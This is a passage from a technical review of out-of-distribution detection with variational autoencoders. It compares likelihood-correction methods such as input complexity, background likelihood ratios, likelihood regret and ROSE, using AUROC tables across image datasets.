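$$D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_\theta w_\theta^2}, \qquad w_\theta = \frac{p(x|\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(x|\theta')}$$

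If all 200 decoders give the image the same likelihood, the score is 200. If one gives it a much higher likelihood than the others, the score is close to 1, which marks the image as an outlier. With only two decoders, a difference of 5 nats brings the score down to 1.01, and larger differences hardly change it. The standard deviation of the log-likelihoods keeps growing as the differences grow, which may be why it usually worked better.

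The next table gives the AUROCs for that standard deviation. Bayes by Backpropagation learns a mean and a spread for every weight. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) collects decoders along a random path through the possible weights. Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) fits a bell curve to the weights that ordinary training passes through.

| Method | Training time (minutes) | Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
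|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backpropagation | 1,628 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.933 |
| SGHMC | 1,473 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.925 | 0.947 |
| SWAG | 371 | 0.199 | 0.804 | 0.713 | 0.593 |

An ordinary VAE took 345 minutes to train. WAIC performed much worse, with AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.60 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.61 to 0.64 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

The first two methods' results conflict with Yong's on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the Bernoulli VAE's variance had an AUROC of 0.051. Yong's VAE varied the codes, while Glazunov and Zarras varied the decoders. That difference can't fully explain the conflict, because Yong's group also tried Bayesian autoencoders with varying weights, and their AUROCs with Bernoulli noise were only 0.09 to 0.21.

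Glazunov and Zarras also differ from Yong in estimating each likelihood by importance sampling, using codes from the encoder. These estimates are noisy when the codes suit an image badly, so their standard deviation may partly measure how well the encoder fits the image. Yong's score uses only reconstructions and can't measure this in the same way. Neither study tested this possibility.

### Input complexity

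Serrà and colleagues proposed in 2019 that likelihoods favour simple images, and that the score should compensate for this. As Xiao and colleagues describe the method, the user compresses the image with a lossless format such as PNG or JPEG 2000 and subtracts the length of the file, $L(x)$ in bits per pixel value, from the model's score:

$$\mathrm{IC}(x) = \frac{-\log_2 p(x)}{d} - L(x)$$

A high score marks an outlier, an image that the VAE describes less efficiently than expected given its simplicity. The compressor acts as a second, general-purpose model of images, so the score is a kind of likelihood ratio.

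The next table applies the formula to the average scores that Xiao and colleagues published for their categorical VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The compressed lengths are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Image | VAE score | Compressed length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 4.12 | 6 | −1.88 |
| House number | 3.63 | 4 | −0.37 |
| Constant | 2.49 | 0 | 2.49 |
| Random noise | 5.98 | 8 | −2.02 |

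After the correction, house numbers and constant images score above the photographs, as outliers should, but random noise scores below the photographs and so looks familiar. The published AUROCs show the same pattern. With PNG, they are 0.912 for house numbers, 1 for constant images and 0.032 for noise. Xiao and colleagues explain the failure on noise by saying that VAE likelihoods vary over a narrow range, so the larger differences in file size dominate the score.

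The VAE's score of 5.98 for noise can't be correct as a number of bits. Uniform noise over 256 levels has an entropy of 8 bits per value, and no model's average score can be lower than the entropy. The importance-weighted bound can only raise the average. The score may be in nats instead, since 5.98 nats equals 8.63 bits. If the whole column is in nats, the photographs score 5.94 bits, and the corrected scores become −0.06 for photographs and 0.63 for noise, which is the right order. The reported failure on noise may therefore come partly from subtracting bits from nats.

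*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* reports the same failure, but it reused Xiao's code for this score. Chauhan and colleagues also found that the score performed worse on noise, though they don't state the unit of their likelihoods.

A more serious objection is that the method does poorly when the training and test datasets are swapped. When Xiao and colleagues trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the PNG version had an AUROC of 0.524, compared with 0.982 for plain likelihood. They found a similar AUROC of 0.518 with Glow, whose published scores for noise are consistent with being measured in bits. The correction penalises simple images whether they are familiar or not.

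### Likelihood ratios against a background model

Ren and colleagues (2019) attributed the inversion to the background, such as the black area around a digit. Their method trains a second model on corrupted copies of the training images, in which random values replace 10% to 30% of the pixels. The corruption destroys the shape of objects but leaves general background statistics, so the second model should learn mainly the background. The score is

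$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\text{main}}(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

and a low value marks an outlier. If both models describe a black background equally well, its contribution cancels. With Bernoulli noise, the perfect-reconstruction score would cancel too. The VAE comparisons used categorical noise, however, so they don't test this.

In Xiao's VAEs, replacing plain likelihood with the ratio raised the AUROC on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.201 to 0.924, but on CIFAR-10 against SVHN only from 0.193 to 0.265. It also made constant images harder to detect for the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, lowering the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.775. Xiao and colleagues think the method needs a model that describes individual pixels precisely, as Glow and PixelCNN do, whereas a VAE's short code smooths out the background.

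### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues' own method compares a VAE's score for an image with the best score it could have achieved by encoding that image differently. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and retrain the encoder on this one image for 100 steps, to raise its ELBO.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate.

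The difference is the likelihood regret. For a familiar image, the encoder should already be close to the best choice, so the regret should be small. If the ELBO is used for both estimates, the regret is

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\right) - \mathrm{KL}\left(\hat{q}(z)\,\|\,p(z|x)\right)$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the retrained encoder's distribution. The true log-likelihood is the same before and after, so it cancels, along with any advantage for black pixels or simple images. In the toy model with two latent codes, replacing the equal-weight encoder with the best one raises the ELBO from −3.219 to −2.996. The regret is 0.223, although $p(x)$ is 0.05 throughout.

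Likelihood regret measures how badly the encoder fits an image. In a first experiment on 1,000 images from each dataset, it raised the AUROC from 0.165 to 0.999 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and from 0.161 to 0.876 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. These results are strong evidence that loose bounds don't cause the inversion. Retraining the encoder raises the likelihood estimates more for outliers than for inliers, so a tighter bound would make outliers score even higher relative to inliers.

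The method fails if the decoder is retrained as well. The AUROC drops to 0.124 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and to 0.001 on random noise, because a flexible decoder can adapt to any single image. Retraining only the encoder allows less adaptation because the latent code is short.

### The scores on the same VAEs

Xiao and colleagues compared these methods on categorical VAEs. The table gives AUROCs.

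| Training set → outliers | Likelihood regret | Complexity, PNG | Complexity, JPEG 2000 | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.988 | 0.946 | 0.553 | 0.924 |
| Fashion-MNIST → noise | 1 | 0.453 | 1 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST → constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.775 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.265 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.447 |
| CIFAR-10 → noise | 0.994 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 1 |
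| CIFAR-10 → constant | 0.974 | 1 | 1 | 0.470 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.524 | 0.608 | 0.936 |
| SVHN → noise | 1 | 0.235 | 0.105 | 1 |
| SVHN → constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.136 |

Likelihood regret is the only score with an AUROC of about 0.7 or higher in every row. It was weakest on varied photographs, scoring 0.714 on CelebA and 0.691 on the scenes in LSUN. It also did slightly worse than plain likelihood on SVHN against CIFAR-10, where plain likelihood already worked. On digits, the complexity score had an AUROC of 0.946 with PNG but only 0.553 with JPEG 2000, so the choice of file format can greatly affect how well this correction works.

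Regret is also the slowest of these scores. Xiao and colleagues found that it adds less than 0.3 seconds per image. Input complexity adds almost no time, while the background ratio requires training a second VAE and computing two likelihoods.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* ran a second comparison and added a faster score, called ROSE. It estimates how much the network's weights would have to change if the test image joined the training set:

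$$S(x) = g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the weights, and $F$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over training images. An image scores highly if its gradient points in directions in which the gradients of training images rarely point. The researchers compute the score for each layer of the encoder, rescale it and take the largest value.

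On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, ROSE had an AUROC of 0.995 and likelihood regret had 0.964. Regret did better on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with 0.953 compared with 0.907 for ROSE. ROSE was faster, processing about 110 images per second compared with about 2.5 for regret. Neither did much better than chance on CIFAR-10 against LSUN, where ROSE had an AUROC of 0.526 and regret had 0.513. The background ratio had an AUROC of 0.050 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, even lower than in Xiao's experiment, where the second model had been trained with a stronger penalty on large weights.

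### Changing the brightness of the outliers

The same study tested whether detectors still recognise outliers when their brightness changes. The researchers trained models on CIFAR-10 and multiplied the brightness of SVHN images by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. Their VAE setup follows earlier work that used categorical noise, although they don't name the noise model themselves.

They tried several ways of corrupting the images for the background model, including random pixels, Gaussian blur and a blur that removes weak frequencies. They also tested random network distillation (RND), which trains a separate network to treat original and corrupted images differently, without using VAE likelihoods. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

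| Detector | 0.2× | 0.6× | Original | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background ratio, random pixels | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.208 | 0.457 |
| Background ratio, Gaussian blur | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.638 | 0.312 |
| Background ratio, frequency blur | 0.653 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.886 |
| RND, random pixels | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.360 | 0.496 |
| RND, Gaussian blur | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.939 | 0.926 | 0.907 |
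| ROSE | 0.809 | 0.861 | 0.907 | 0.934 | 0.965 |

With Gaussian blur, the background ratio has an AUROC of 0.947 on house numbers at their original brightness, but only 0.312 when the same images are made brighter. Tests on the standard dataset alone would not reveal this failure.

Random network distillation with Gaussian blur remained reliable on SVHN at every brightness, but not on CelebA, where its AUROC was 0.053 for the darkest faces and 0.917 for the brightest. ROSE's AUROC varied less on CelebA, from 0.774 to 0.976. The published brightness tables don't include likelihood regret, input complexity or bias correction, so it is unclear how stable these methods are across brightness levels.

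### Does a successful correction identify the cause?

A correction can succeed on a pair of datasets for reasons unrelated to the cause of the inversion. Ranking images by file size, without any VAE, would flag many house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs because the house numbers are simpler. The same ranking would fail if the house numbers were the familiar images. Chauhan and colleagues call this kind of success "over-correction".

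For example, in one of their own experiments they replaced contrast stretching with whitening, which equalises the variance of an image's colour channels and removes the correlations between them. With bias correction and continuous Bernoulli noise, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.85, but one trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of only 0.39. The SVHN-trained VAE was even worse at detecting traffic photographs of cars, with an AUROC of 0.05.

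The sum of the two AUROCs helps expose such cases, because it approaches 2 only if each model favours its own dataset. The next table lists this sum, calculated from the published results.

| Score | Noise model | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood (Xiao and colleagues) | Categorical | 0.193 | 0.982 | 1.18 |
| Variance across codes (Yong and colleagues) | Bernoulli | 0.051 | 0.948 | 1.00 |
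| Background ratio (Xiao and colleagues) | Categorical | 0.265 | 0.936 | 1.20 |
| Bias correction with whitening (Chauhan and colleagues) | Continuous Bernoulli | 0.85 | 0.39 | 1.24 |
| Complexity, PNG (Xiao and colleagues) | Categorical | 0.912 | 0.524 | 1.44 |
| Likelihood regret (Xiao and colleagues) | Categorical | 0.875 | 0.924 | 1.80 |
| Standard deviation across decoders, SGHMC (Glazunov and Zarras) | Bernoulli | 0.925 | 0.947 | 1.87 |

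Whitening reverses the order of the two datasets but doesn't make that order depend much more on the training data. Correcting for input complexity does somewhat better. Only likelihood regret and the standard deviation across decoders reliably identify the familiar dataset, whichever of the two the VAE was trained on. Regret works by cancelling the likelihood, so its success can't explain why house numbers have a high likelihood. It does show that the trained VAE contains information about which images are familiar, and that the likelihood doesn't reflect this information.

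The evidence for pixel bias on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST is stronger because several independent changes give the same result. Gaussian noise, bias correction and the variance of the log-likelihood all remove the advantage of black pixels, and all give AUROCs near 1. Likelihood regret cancels that advantage too, but it also works with categorical noise, whose formula has no such bias, so its success is weaker evidence that pixel bias is the cause.

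K, S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that likelihood ratios, WAIC, complexity corrections and regret all reduce an image to a few numbers based on its overall likelihood. They use a probabilistic circuit instead of a VAE. This is a network that can compute the exact probability of any part of its input, and they compare likelihoods at many points inside it. Unlike the VAE scores, which apply to single images, their method applies to batches of inputs.

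Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use continuous flows, which gradually transform an image into a code of the same size. For a familiar image, the numbers in the code should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The researchers flag an image as unfamiliar if the numbers have the wrong distribution or are correlated with one another. This test doesn't use likelihood, but it depends on a code with thousands of numbers, and a typical VAE code has at most a few hundred.

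They also warn about how experimenters resize images. In earlier work by Heng and colleagues, a detector separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged to match the larger ones, but the AUROC fell to 0.502 when the larger images were shrunk instead. The detector had apparently been picking up the blur that enlargement leaves.
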